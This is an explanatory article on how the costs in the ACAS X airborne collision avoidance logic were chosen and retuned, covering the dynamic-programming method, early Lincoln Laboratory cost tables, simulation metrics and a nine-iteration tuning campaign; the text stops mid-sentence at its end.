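# How the costs in the ACAS X collision avoidance logic were set and retuned

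## How ACAS X turns costs into advisories

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of on-board systems that track nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tell pilots how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009 to replace TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. Both systems work independently of air traffic control and matter mostly in the last minute before two aircraft would meet. Engineers wrote the TCAS II logic by hand as rules, whereas a computer works out the ACAS X logic by minimising expected cost. Engineers shape that logic by choosing the cost assigned to each unwanted event.

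ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and an optional extension, ACAS Xo, serves special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. In 2026 ACAS Xa is an accepted standard, and its current specification dates from June 2023. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), ACAS Xa has met international requirements since November 2022 and has been approved for European airspace since March 2025. However, in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, had asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft, but in 2026 the FAA did not commit to doing so, The Air Current reported.

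### What the pilots see and hear

TCAS II and ACAS Xa give two levels of warning. A traffic alert (TA) is the announcement "Traffic, traffic" and a highlighted symbol on the traffic display. It helps the pilots find the other aircraft, the intruder, by eye and prepare for a possible manoeuvre, but it is not an instruction to make one. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to make a manoeuvre or to avoid one. The pilots hear the instruction, and the vertical speed indicator shows the rates to fly in green and the rates to avoid in red.

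All these advisories are vertical. Airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and a climb or descent leaves the aircraft on its route. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, list one set of advisories for both systems:

| Advisory | Instruction to the pilots | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min | Corrective, and the most disruptive type |
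| Increase climb or descent | Go to 2,500 ft/min in the same direction | Corrective; a strengthening of the first |
| Level off | Bring the vertical rate to zero | Corrective, but often what the pilots meant to do anyway |
| Limit vertical speed | Stay level, or keep within 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min | Preventive |
| Maintain climb or descent | Keep the present rate, where it exceeds 1,500 ft/min | Preventive |

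A corrective advisory requires a change of vertical rate, while a preventive one only rules out certain changes. As the encounter develops, the system may strengthen an advisory, weaken it, or reverse it from climb to descend or vice versa. The sequence ends with "Clear of conflict". If both aircraft carry a system, the two systems exchange messages over a data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

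### Why the TCAS II rules were hard to change

TCAS II extends the present paths of both aircraft in straight lines and issues an advisory if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small enough. It first computes a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical room. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that gives the required separation. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, work through a case where the requirement is 400 ft and the better direction is down. Limiting the climb to 500 ft/min leaves too little room, and so does forbidding a climb. A descent at 1,500 ft/min leaves enough, so TCAS II issues that advisory rather than the one for 2,500 ft/min.

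Sensors make errors, pilots respond late or not at all, and intruders change their vertical rate. The TCAS engineers handled these cases by adding rules and parameter settings, many of them heuristic, and these came to depend on one another and on the particular sensors in use.

Version 7.1, the current version, made two main changes. It replaced the "Adjust vertical speed" advisory with "Level off", because some pilots had responded to the older wording by increasing their vertical rate. It also added a rule for reversing advisories, because version 7.0 could fail to reverse one when both aircraft were moving in the same vertical direction and stayed within 100 ft of each other. That happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the other followed its TCAS advisory to descend, and 71 people died. The new rule detects this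 geometry, but for two equipped aircraft it applies only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before closest approach.

Developing and validating this short list of changes took nearly six years, according to Holland and colleagues. Katz and colleagues explain that changing any rule or parameter can affect collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small change needs extensive analysis before approval.

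### From costs to a logic table

The ACAS X engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions made under uncertainty. They specify the possible situations (states), the actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action, and a cost for the events that matter.

A state in the vertical logic consists of five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The advisory in force is included because the model needs it to apply the cost of a reversal. The actions are the advisories, plus the option of giving none. The probabilities describe how the state may change over the next second, given that the intruder accelerates at random and the pilots respond after a varying delay.

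A near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, has a large cost. Issuing an advisory has a small cost, and strengthening or reversing it adds further costs. Ending an advisory brings a small reward, which discourages needlessly long ones. Katz and colleagues maximise rewards, while most of the earlier papers minimise costs, but the calculation is the same with the sign changed.

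Dynamic programming solves this model backwards in time. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain it with a grid in which each column is a moment and each row a relative altitude. In the last column, the moment of potential collision, the costs are known: high in the middle box, where the aircraft meet, and nil elsewhere. The computer then steps back one column. For every box and every action it works out

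*expected cost of the action = cost charged now + the sum, over all possible next states, of (probability of that state × lowest expected cost from there).*

The action with the smallest result is the best one for that box, and its cost becomes the cost of the box. The computer then uses each completed column to fill in the one before it. The finished logic table holds an expected cost for every action in every state. The 2012 version had up to 10 million states. Its table took up about 300 MB, and a desktop computer produced it in about ten minutes.

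Suppose, with invented figures, that an NMAC costs 1,000, an advisory costs 20, and this is the last chance to act. If the risk of an NMAC is 1% with no advisory and 0.2% with a climb advisory, the expected cost is 10 with no advisory and 20 + 2 = 22 with the climb, so giving no advisory is better. If the risks are 6% and 0.5%, the expected costs are 60 and 25, and the logic should issue the climb advisory. Raising the cost of an advisory from 20 to 60 would bring the expected cost of that climb to 65, so the optimal logic would give no advisory despite the 6% risk of an NMAC. Multiplying all the costs by ten would not change any of these decisions, because they depend only on the ratios between the costs.

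Earlier in an encounter, the logic can give no advisory now and still give one a second later, and the expected cost of waiting includes the best use of that option. This produces behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out a notch in the alerting region in plots of a simplified table. When the two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the logic holds the advisory back until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. The delay avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advisories that would later need reversing. It surprised many people with years of experience on TCAS, which has no such delay. The plots also show that an aircraft already climbing but still below the intruder sometimes does best to keep climbing through the intruder's altitude, because too little time remains to pass underneath.

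### Once a second on board

During flight ACAS X does not solve the model again. It looks up the answer, once per second, in four steps:

1. The surveillance module produces a set of possible states, each with a weight for how likely it is, in place of the single best estimate that TCAS uses.
2. For each possible state the system reads the cost of every action from the table, interpolating between the stored points, and then takes the weighted average.
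3. It adds any online costs.
4. It selects the action with the lowest total, which may be no advisory at all.

The system applies online costs on board, whereas offline costs are used to compute the table. Online costs cover requirements that would be hard to fit into the decision process. One discourages descend advisories close to the ground. Another, which is very large, applies to any advisory that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft's system. A developer can therefore alter the system's behaviour by changing an offline cost and recomputing the table, or by changing an online cost and leaving the table as it is.

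### Costs and performance metrics

The costs are inputs that the developers fix before the optimisation. They cannot tell from the reversal cost alone how many reversals pilots will experience. To find out, they compute the table, run the logic through a large number of simulated encounters, and count the reversals. Counts like this are the performance metrics they use to judge the logic. There is no formula for calculating the metrics from the costs, or for finding the costs that would produce a desired alert rate.

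A table can be optimal for its costs and still fail the developers' acceptance standard, for several reasons. The costs act jointly: delaying the first advisory near equal altitude prevents some reversals, so a cost that affects the timing of that advisory can change the number of reversals even if the reversal cost stays the same. Some metrics also concern factors that the decision process leaves out. Holland and colleagues broke alerts down by airport, class of airspace and type of operator, which are not among the five quantities in a state. Finally, the optimiser minimises one sum, in which a gain in one place can offset a loss in another, whereas the developers required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every metric separately.

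The developers therefore tune the costs by trial and error. They find a deficiency in the simulation results, decide which costs probably affect it, change those, and run everything again. One such effort took fifteen months. Computing a new table takes only ten minutes, which is an advantage over rewriting rules, but most of the work is in the evaluation, which has to be repeated for every new table.

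Holland and colleagues sort the metrics into three groups. The main safety metric is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 1.48% for the version of ACAS X they reported in 2013, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Some of the NMACs that occur with the system are unresolved, meaning they would also have happened without it, and others are induced, meaning they would not have happened if the system had not intervened.

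| | Induced | Unresolved | Total risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X (2013) | 0.809% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

The two published parts for TCAS add up to 3.52%, slightly less than the published total. ACAS X halved the induced NMACs but cut the unresolved ones by about two thirds, so induced NMACs made up more than half of the remaining risk. Analysts usually give induced NMACs more attention, and an increase in them might not show in a single overall ratio.

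Risk ratios also depend heavily on how the simulation is set up. Kochenderfer and colleagues had put the risk ratio for TCAS at 8.96% only a year earlier. A figure for ACAS X therefore means little unless it is compared with a TCAS figure from the same encounters, with the same sensor noise and assumptions about pilot response, as in the 2013 comparison.

Operational suitability is how much the system disturbs ordinary traffic, measured primarily by the frequency of alerts in encounters that were never dangerous. Pilot acceptability is whether crews will understand and trust the advisories they hear. The rate of reversals affects it because a pilot who has just begun to climb may be confused by an order to descend, or slow to follow it. Altitude crossings also affect it because pilots are reluctant to climb towards an intruder overhead, even when that action has the lowest expected cost.

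### Generated and recorded encounters

The developers measure safety with generated encounters because NMACs are so rare that recordings of real traffic contain too few for a reliable estimate. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that led much of the work, used nine months of US radar data to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another. The developers calculate the risk ratio from millions of artificial encounters drawn from this model and use a European model as a further check.

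To assess disruption, the developers replayed recordings of real traffic with ACAS X in place of TCAS. The recordings came from the TCAS Resolution Advisory Monitoring System (TRAMS), part of an FAA monitoring programme, which had collected more than 100,000 encounters in 21 busy terminal areas. They also showed where TCAS was troublesome. About 51% of the alerts came when aircraft were passing 500 ft apart vertically under visual separation, which is a normal and safe procedure. Another 15% came in airport traffic patterns, 12% on approaches to parallel runways, and 6% during controlled separation of 1,000 ft.

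The recordings are biased because they include only encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory. They are well suited to counting the alerts that ACAS X would remove, but they omit traffic in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not. Smaller models of particular procedures, such as parallel approaches or level flight 500 ft apart, partly fill that gap because they generate encounters whether or not TCAS would have alerted.

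## The first cost table, 2009–2011

The starting costs for tuning ACAS X by trial and error came from two studies at Lincoln Laboratory. The FAA's TCAS programme office began funding this work in the 2009 financial year to see whether a computer could derive collision avoidance logic from a model of aircraft behaviour and a list of costs. The 2010 study had two costs, one for an NMAC and one for an alert. In both studies, "alert" means a resolution advisory, never a traffic alert. The 2011 study had five costs, and the same five numbers appear on an FAA slide from 2014.

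### One advisory and one alert cost

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, gave every encounter the cost

*C + λA,*

where C is 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 if it does not, A is 1 if the system alerts and 0 if it does not, and λ (lambda) is the cost of an alert relative to that of an NMAC. They set λ to 0.1, by their own account arbitrarily.

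The model was built to demonstrate the method, so it was simple. The two aircraft fly straight at each other at a constant closing speed. The intruder has no collision avoidance system, the sensors make no errors, and the pilot always responds after exactly five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g. The logic can issue only one advisory, to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min, and it stays in force until the encounter ends, whatever the intruder does.

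Kochenderfer and colleagues ran this logic and TCAS II version 7.1 through 500,000 encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model of US radar data. This simulation was three-dimensional and included sensor errors.

| | Optimised logic, λ = 0.1 | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with an alert | 13.1% | 51.1% |
| Risk ratio | 13.6% | 5.54% |
| Unresolved part | 9.19% | 2.89% |
| Induced part | 4.43% | 2.64% |

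The optimised logic alerted about a quarter as often as TCAS but left nearly two and a half times the risk. Part of the gap comes from the alert cost, λ. The simulation used only λ = 0.1, and a lower value would have produced more alerts and fewer NMACs. The head-on model also hurt the logic's performance, since real aircraft turn and often miss each other sideways.

One example encounter shows a fault in the list of actions rather than in the cost. An intruder is climbing at about 1,800 ft/min towards the altitude of the equipped aircraft. After 21 seconds, the logic orders the equipped aircraft to descend and pass below the intruder. The pilot starts down five seconds later, but the intruder levels off at almost the same time, and an NMAC follows because the logic cannot change its order. TCAS also orders a descent, but it then strengthens the advisory and the aircraft pass safely.

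The cost function also did not reward extra vertical separation. Misses of 101 ft and 1,000 ft both had a cost of zero. TCAS always targets more than 100 ft, and it produced the larger vertical separation in 16% of the encounters, compared with 7% for the optimised logic. The separations were equal in the remaining 77%, mostly because neither system alerted.

### Adding strengthening and reversal

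Pilot behaviour was a further reason to let advisories change, because a first advisory chosen on the assumption of a prompt response may be wrong a few seconds later. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite TCAS monitoring data from the Boston area for June 2005 to January 2006, in which only 13% of pilot responses met the TCAS assumption that pilots begin to respond within five seconds and reach 1,500 ft/min. In another 63%, the pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but less promptly or less firmly. In the remaining 24%, they manoeuvred in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because they could see the intruder and judged the advisory unnecessary.

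In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos let the logic change an advisory after issuing it. The first advisory is still a climb or a descent at 1,500 ft/min. The logic can then strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, reverse it or end it, and can later weaken a strengthened advisory. The modelled pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g, and to a change after three seconds, accelerating at a third of g. To track these changes, the model needs 23 values for the advisory in force, up from 11 in the 2010 model. The time horizon also grew from 20 seconds to 40, and the number of states rose from 2.1 million to 8.7 million.

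If changes cost nothing, the logic would make one whenever it lowered the risk at all, and pilots might hear a string of contradictory orders. Each kind of change therefore has its own cost:

| Event | Cost in 2011 | Reward on the FAA slide of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | −1 |
| Alert | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict | −0.0001 | +0.0001 |

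The signs differ only because the slide lists rewards instead of costs. Later versions of the logic had more costs, including one on differences in vertical rate, so the slide probably illustrates the method rather than showing the settings of a version being tested at the time.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", but they gave an alert a low cost compared with an NMAC. They also gave a strengthening a slightly lower cost than a reversal because a strengthening requires a less severe manoeuvre.

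With these costs, the new logic had 3 NMACs in one million simulated head-on encounters, where TCAS had 169. It issued 690,406 alerts against 994,317 for TCAS, and 9,569 reversals against 197,315. It did worse only on strengthenings, with 92,946 against 40,470. The test favoured the new logic because the encounters came from the same model of random accelerations that the computer had used in the optimisation. The encounters were also far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. Without any collision avoidance system, about 13% of the pairs would have passed within 100 ft vertically.

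The logic had a smaller advantage over TCAS in a more realistic test, which used encounters based on radar data, sensor errors like those of TCAS, and a version of the logic that allows for horizontal movement. The costs were the same except for a much smaller clear-of-conflict reward. The probability of an NMAC was about half that with TCAS (0.0070% against 0.0143%), and alerts occurred in 20% of encounters instead of 50%. But the logic strengthened an advisory in 10.7% of encounters, nine times as often as TCAS. More than half of the encounters with an alert therefore included a strengthening, compared with about one in forty for TCAS. Pilots would often have had to follow a second instruction, which suggests that the strengthening cost of 0.009 was too low.

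### Reading the costs as probabilities

Because a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a cost of 1, every other cost in the table is equivalent to a probability of an NMAC. An alert with a cost of 0.01 is equivalent to a 1% chance of an NMAC.

Only the ratios between the costs affect the decisions, but setting the cost of an NMAC to 1 makes the one-step rule easy to state. If there is no later chance to act, an alert lowers the expected cost when it reduces the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.01.

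Changes of advisory work in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a climb advisory is in force. Staying with the climb carries an NMAC risk of 0.04, and reversing to a descent carries 0.02. If a reversal costs 0.01, reversing costs 0.03 in total, so the logic reverses. If a reversal costs 0.03, the total is 0.05, so the logic stays with the climb, at twice the risk. Raising the reversal cost therefore reduces reversals by leaving some aircraft on the more dangerous course. The logic can still reverse at this higher cost if the difference in risk is large enough. The developers later used a ban to deal with repeated reversals.

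The gap between 0.009 for a strengthening and 0.01 for a reversal corresponds to a probability of only 0.001, so it matters little unless both changes are about equally safe. The logic strengthened ten times as often as it reversed, and that difference must come mostly from the encounters themselves, because an aircraft already descending will usually gain more room by descending faster than by starting to climb.

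Tests with two intruders showed that small changes in the alert cost can matter too. The logic looks up the expected costs for each intruder separately, then combines them. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give the figures for one such encounter, with the alert cost set at 0.001. The last row shows the sums.

| | Descend | Climb | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
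| Second intruder, moving away | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
| Sum of the two | 0.00695 | 0.00841 | 0.00601 |

In this encounter the logic used the larger cost for each action and issued the descend advisory. If it had added the costs, it would have counted the cost of the same alert twice, and giving no advisory would have had the lowest cost. Over 500,000 encounters with perfect sensors, adding the costs lowered the share of encounters with an alert from 60.7% to 54.6% and raised the number of NMACs by about a third.

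### When the logic can wait

The one-step rule fails when there is still time to alert later, because the expected cost of giving no advisory now accounts for that possibility.

In another example with invented figures, an alert now costs 0.014 in total, made up of 0.01 for the alert itself and 0.004 for the NMAC risk that remains. Never alerting carries a risk of 0.05, so under the one-step rule the logic would alert. But in this example there is a 60% chance that the intruder will turn out in the next second to be no threat. In the other 40% of cases, an alert at that point leaves a risk of 0.015. Waiting therefore costs 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.015) = 0.010, which is less than 0.014, so the logic should wait. If the later alert left a risk of 0.03, waiting would cost 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.016, and the logic should alert at once. Waiting is worthwhile when the expected saving from avoided alerts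 is greater than the added risk.

In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a small constructed example to show that a threshold on the probability of conflict cannot replace dynamic programming. In the example, a conflict may still follow if the system alerts immediately, but waiting one step and then alerting is certain to prevent it. If the system never alerts, a conflict is certain. A threshold rule based on the probability of conflict without an alert therefore uses a value of 1 and alerts immediately, while dynamic programming waits one step before alerting and avoids the conflict.

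In the simulated encounters, the expected costs of the logic's options were often close. In a head-on encounter from Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, the expected costs after 15 seconds were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. The alert itself accounts for 0.01 of the 0.012. Much of the 0.013 for no advisory is probably also the cost of an alert that the logic would have had to issue a little later. The logic ordered the descent and strengthened it eight seconds later, as the intruder levelled off. The aircraft passed 396 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS ordered a climb after four seconds and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart.

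### The clear-of-conflict reward

The costs of alerts, strengthenings and reversals do not cause the logic to end an advisory. The alert cost is the same whether the advisory lasts five seconds or forty, and continuing the advisory after the danger is over adds no further cost.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give a clear-of-conflict reward of 0.0001 for every second without an active advisory, including the seconds before the first alert. In 2013, Holland and colleagues instead described a reward given when an alert ends.

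The two schemes would have slightly different effects. The model assumes that advisories do not affect horizontal motion, so they do not change the length of an encounter. Rewarding each silent second is therefore equivalent to adding a cost for each second of alert. With the costs in the table, an alert lasting D seconds costs 0.01 + 0.0001D, or 0.012 for 20 seconds. The optimal logic ends the advisory as soon as one more second would reduce the other expected costs by less than 0.0001. A single reward at the end of an alert would also favour ending it, but would have much less effect on when it ended.

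The tests with two intruders included runs with and without the reward. The figures below are from runs with simulated sensor errors like those of TCAS and the logic that takes the larger of the two expected costs.

| | Reward of 0.0001 | No reward | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 100,000 encounters | 199 | 142 | 296 |
| Encounters with an alert | 71.2% | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 25.7% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
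| Encounters with a reversal | 1.63% | 1.60% | 0.66% |
| Advisory changes per encounter | 1.90 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| Seconds of alert per encounter | 11.8 | 18.5 | 19.5 |

The reward cut the alert time by more than a third, as intended, but it also raised the number of NMACs by 40%, doubled the number of advisory changes and nearly tripled the number of strengthenings. The number of reversals hardly changed. With or without the reward, reversals were more than twice as common as with TCAS, which is the opposite of the result for a single intruder.

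The side effects were large partly because the alert cost in these runs was 0.001, a tenth of the value in the first table. Ten seconds without an alert therefore earned a reward equal to the cost of an alert. The logic could end an advisory early and issue a new one for 0.001 if the threat returned, while a strengthening cost 0.009 and a reversal 0.01. The extra strengthenings probably occurred because the reward also favoured starting the alert later, which left less time and required a faster climb or descent. With an alert cost of 0.01, the same reward would have been much smaller relative to that cost, and its effects would probably have been smaller too.

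### Safety curves

Both studies used curves to show the effect of the alert cost. The developers computed the logic for a series of alert costs from 0 to 1, with everything else fixed, and simulated each version. They then plotted the share of encounters without an NMAC against the share with an alert. An alert cost near 0 gives a point at the top right, where the logic nearly always alerts and nearly always prevents the NMAC. An alert cost near 1 gives a point at the bottom left, where the logic hardly ever alerts.

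For the cost function of 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues proved that no other logic can have the same alert rate as the optimal logic and fewer near mid-air collisions. Such a logic would have a lower expected cost, and the optimal logic already has the lowest possible. The proof holds only if encounters behave as the model assumes and the grid of states is fine enough. In their simulations, the grid was too coarse in places. With the least random movement, the optimised logic's conflict rate never fell below 0.6%, while threshold rules with enough alerts reached zero.

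The slope of the curve is the rate at which the logic trades alerts for NMACs. If the logic is optimal for an alert cost of λ, a small change in λ trades them at a rate of λ NMACs per alert. At λ = 0.01, removing a hundred alerts would cause one more NMAC. Further up the curve, it takes more than a hundred alerts to prevent one NMAC.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos drew a curve for TCAS by varying its sensitivity level, which rises with altitude and makes it alert earlier. The optimised logic matched or exceeded the safety of TCAS with far fewer alerts, in both head-on and three-dimensional encounters. The comparison somewhat favours the optimised logic, because the curves show only NMACs and alerts, which that logic minimises, while TCAS issues some alerts to maintain a vertical margin that the curves do not show.

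Some of the published numbers show the size of the trade. The 2011 study includes a more cautious version of the logic, for which the computer took the worst result of three models with different amounts of random acceleration. In a set of high-risk encounters it gave these results:

| | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious logic, alert cost 0.01 | 96.3% | 0.03% |
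| Cautious logic, alert cost 0.1 | 83.1% | 0.29% |
| TCAS | 92.9% | 1.13% |

Raising the alert cost tenfold removed about one in seven alerts but multiplied NMACs by ten. This added one NMAC for every 50 alerts removed, which is between the ratios implied by the two alert costs, where one NMAC counts as much as 100 alerts at the lower cost and 10 at the higher. Even with the higher alert cost, the logic had about a quarter as many NMACs as TCAS.

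Developers can use a curve like this to choose the alert cost in two ways. They can set a required level of safety and choose the cost that meets it with the fewest alerts, or set a maximum alert rate and choose the cost that gives the most safety within it. Kochenderfer and colleagues recommended working backwards from a safety threshold because people find it hard to think in relative costs.

### A hundred alerts for one NMAC

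Taken literally, an alert cost of 0.01 means accepting one extra NMAC to spare pilots just over 100 alerts. With the 2010 cost of 0.1, just over ten alerts would be enough. The alert cost is not a valuation of lives, although the trade-off looks callous.

An NMAC is a loss of separation and usually not a collision. Two aircraft that pass 400 ft apart at the same altitude have had an NMAC, though no one is hurt. Alerts also carry risks. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that too many alerts can lead to collisions with other nearby aircraft and can make pilots less willing to comply. The single-intruder model includes neither effect, so the alert cost has to account for both and is therefore partly a safety cost.

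The way the two researchers used the alert cost also shows that it was a control setting. They kept the NMAC at 1, the reversal at 0.01 and the strengthening at 0.009 in all the main experiments, but they moved the other two numbers freely:

| Experiment (2011) | Alert cost | Reward per silent second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on encounters | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Encounters in three dimensions | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
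| Pilots who respond after a varying delay | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Sensor errors, randomly accelerating aircraft | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Sensor errors, encounters based on radar data | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Both aircraft equipped | 0.001 | none |
| Two intruders | 0.001 | 0.0001 or none |

The alert cost changed tenfold between experiments because the model or the encounters changed, and with them the alert rate that a given cost produces, not because anyone valued a life differently. An alert cost of 0.01 led to alerts in 69% of the head-on encounters but only 20% of those based on radar data. For the same reason, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos advise lowering the alert cost for an aircraft with poorer sensors, so that safety does not suffer.

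In the head-on version, the logic never issues a first alert in the last five seconds before the aircraft meet, even when an NMAC is almost certain. This behaviour comes from the pilot model and has little to do with the cost ratio. The modelled pilot needs exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert that late cannot prevent an NMAC but still incurs the alert cost of 0.01. Any positive alert cost, however small, would have the same effect. A later version improved the model by giving the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in any given second, starting with the first, so even a late alert has some chance of working. With a model of this kind, the logic can issue alerts right up to the moment of closest approach.

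The curves make the trade-off easier to see, but someone still has to decide how many simulated NMACs are acceptable for a given number of alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos left that decision to the organisations that develop TCAS. They expected a higher strengthening cost to make strengthenings less frequent, but warned that it would also lead to more alerts, more reversals or less safety.

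## Reducing unnecessary climbs and descents in nine tuning iterations

The 2011 logic assigned the same cost to every first advisory. This was enough because it could only issue a climb or a descent at 1,500 ft/min as the first advisory. ACAS Xa can issue the full set of TCAS advisories, some of which disrupt a flight far more than others, and its early versions issued the more disruptive ones too often. Lincoln Laboratory and its partners corrected this in nine tuning iterations over fifteen months.

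Holland and colleagues, who reported the campaign in 2013, write that earlier work had aimed mainly to reduce NMACs and alerts. The campaign also aimed for logic that fitted in with normal traffic and that pilots would accept. The FAA needed this logic for a proof-of-concept flight test in August 2013. Under the plan that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012, a TCAS manufacturer would build the new logic into its existing unit and keep the TCAS sensors, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the logic alone. The tuning also assumed TCAS sensors, so its results do not depend on better surveillance.

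### The tuning cycle

Every run followed the same sequence:

1. The tuning team set the costs and the other design parameters.
2. A computer solved the model for those costs and produced a logic table.
3. The team ran ACAS X and TCAS through identical simulated encounters, with the same sensor noise and the same model of pilot response.
4. Analysts compared the two systems on every performance metric and listed where ACAS X was acceptable and where it was deficient.
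5. They described the behaviour they wanted in place of each deficiency and ranked these requests.
6. The tuning team looked for the costs that affected the behaviour in question and changed them. If no existing cost would do, it added a new term to the cost function.
7. The team computed a new table and began again.

Some requests gave a target rate for a metric, while others were general recommendations, such as to keep reversals rare. The tuning team had to find numbers that satisfied both kinds by trial and error, and it waited for evidence that a change had worked before starting another full round of simulations. A full round included recorded encounters, generated encounters, and a stress test that came from TCAS. To create that test, engineers had altered pairs of flight paths from radar recordings made before TCAS came into use, so that they covered and exceeded the range of situations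 in the recordings. The resulting encounters are very unlikely and hard to resolve.

Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, writes that people put their effort in this cycle into defining the performance metrics. In *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), Castle, an FAA contract engineer, says people still have to judge which encounters are important and whether the system responded "in the way that we expected and wanted".

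In a cycle like this, a fault reaches the list of deficiencies only if some metric measures it, and nobody can write a metric for a fault that nobody has noticed, so the team also checked a good deal by hand.

### What people checked by hand

The set of recorded encounters was far too large to review in full, but analysts examined hundreds one by one over the nine runs. They paid most attention to those in which ACAS X and TCAS behaved very differently. When they found something undesirable, they described it in general terms, and a program then counted it across the whole set to show whether it was common enough to matter.

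In one such encounter, described by Holland and colleagues, the equipped aircraft is descending, and an intruder without a collision avoidance system climbs towards it and then levels off. The two are meant to pass 500 ft apart vertically, with the pilots keeping each other in sight. TCAS orders a descent through the intruder's altitude, reverses this to a climb, and then weakens the climb to "Level off". ACAS X alerts a little later and issues only "Level off", which the pilots were about to do anyway. In a very similar encounter that Kochenderfer and colleagues presented in 2012, an earlier version of the logic issued only "Do not descend", which would also have barely disturbed the flight.

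The analysts also plotted the advisory that each system would give at every combination of relative altitude and time to closest approach. One pair of plots covers two aircraft in level flight, heading straight for each other. About 26 seconds before they pass, TCAS issues a preventive advisory if they are between 350 and 600 ft apart vertically, and a climb or descent if they are closer than that. ACAS X alerts in a much smaller region. Apart from the strengthened advisories, all its alerts come later than those of TCAS, and it gives no alert at a separation of 500 ft. During the tuning campaign, such plots helped the team see why ACAS X did worse than TCAS in some situations and what to change.

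The team had people fly with different versions of the logic in a medium-fidelity flight deck simulator, because the plots and counts could not show what an advisory is like for a busy crew. The simulator let the team check whether the timing and length of the alerts were workable alongside the other tasks of flying.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012) describes a separate phase for collecting opinions of this kind. Once a version had met its numerical targets, pilots and air traffic controllers would review the most important encounters in focus groups and simulations and say whether the advisories were acceptable. The developers would then change the logic again if necessary.

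### Fewer alerts, but more climbs and descents

In the first three runs, ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but issued more climb and descend advisories, so it would have sent pilots away from their planned altitude more often. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that large departures from the flight path add to the workload of pilots and controllers and can create a conflict with a third aircraft.

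The developers measured an advisory's disruption by the difference between the vertical rate it requires and the aircraft's current vertical rate. In practice, they counted climb and descend advisories as disruptive, but not preventive advisories or "Level off."

The general alert cost is the same for a mild advisory and a severe one, so it could not correct the choice between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 ft/min towards the altitude of an intruder above it, and this is the last chance to act. "Level off" would change its vertical rate by 1,000 ft/min, and a descent at 1,500 ft/min would change it by 2,500 ft/min. The NMAC has a cost of 1.

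| | No advisory | Level off | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an NMAC | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Total with an alert cost of 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Total with an alert cost of 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Total with an alert cost of 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.061 |

The descent has the lowest total at the two lower alert costs, and issuing no advisory is best at the highest one. The logic would not choose "Level off" at any alert cost. Raising the cost adds the same amount to both advisories, so the descent keeps its small advantage in safety until the logic stops alerting. A higher alert cost can also make the advisories more severe, because it tends to delay the first alert, and an aircraft with less time left needs a faster climb or descent to get clear.

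The team therefore added a cost that grows with the change of vertical rate. The expected cost of an advisory then has three parts:

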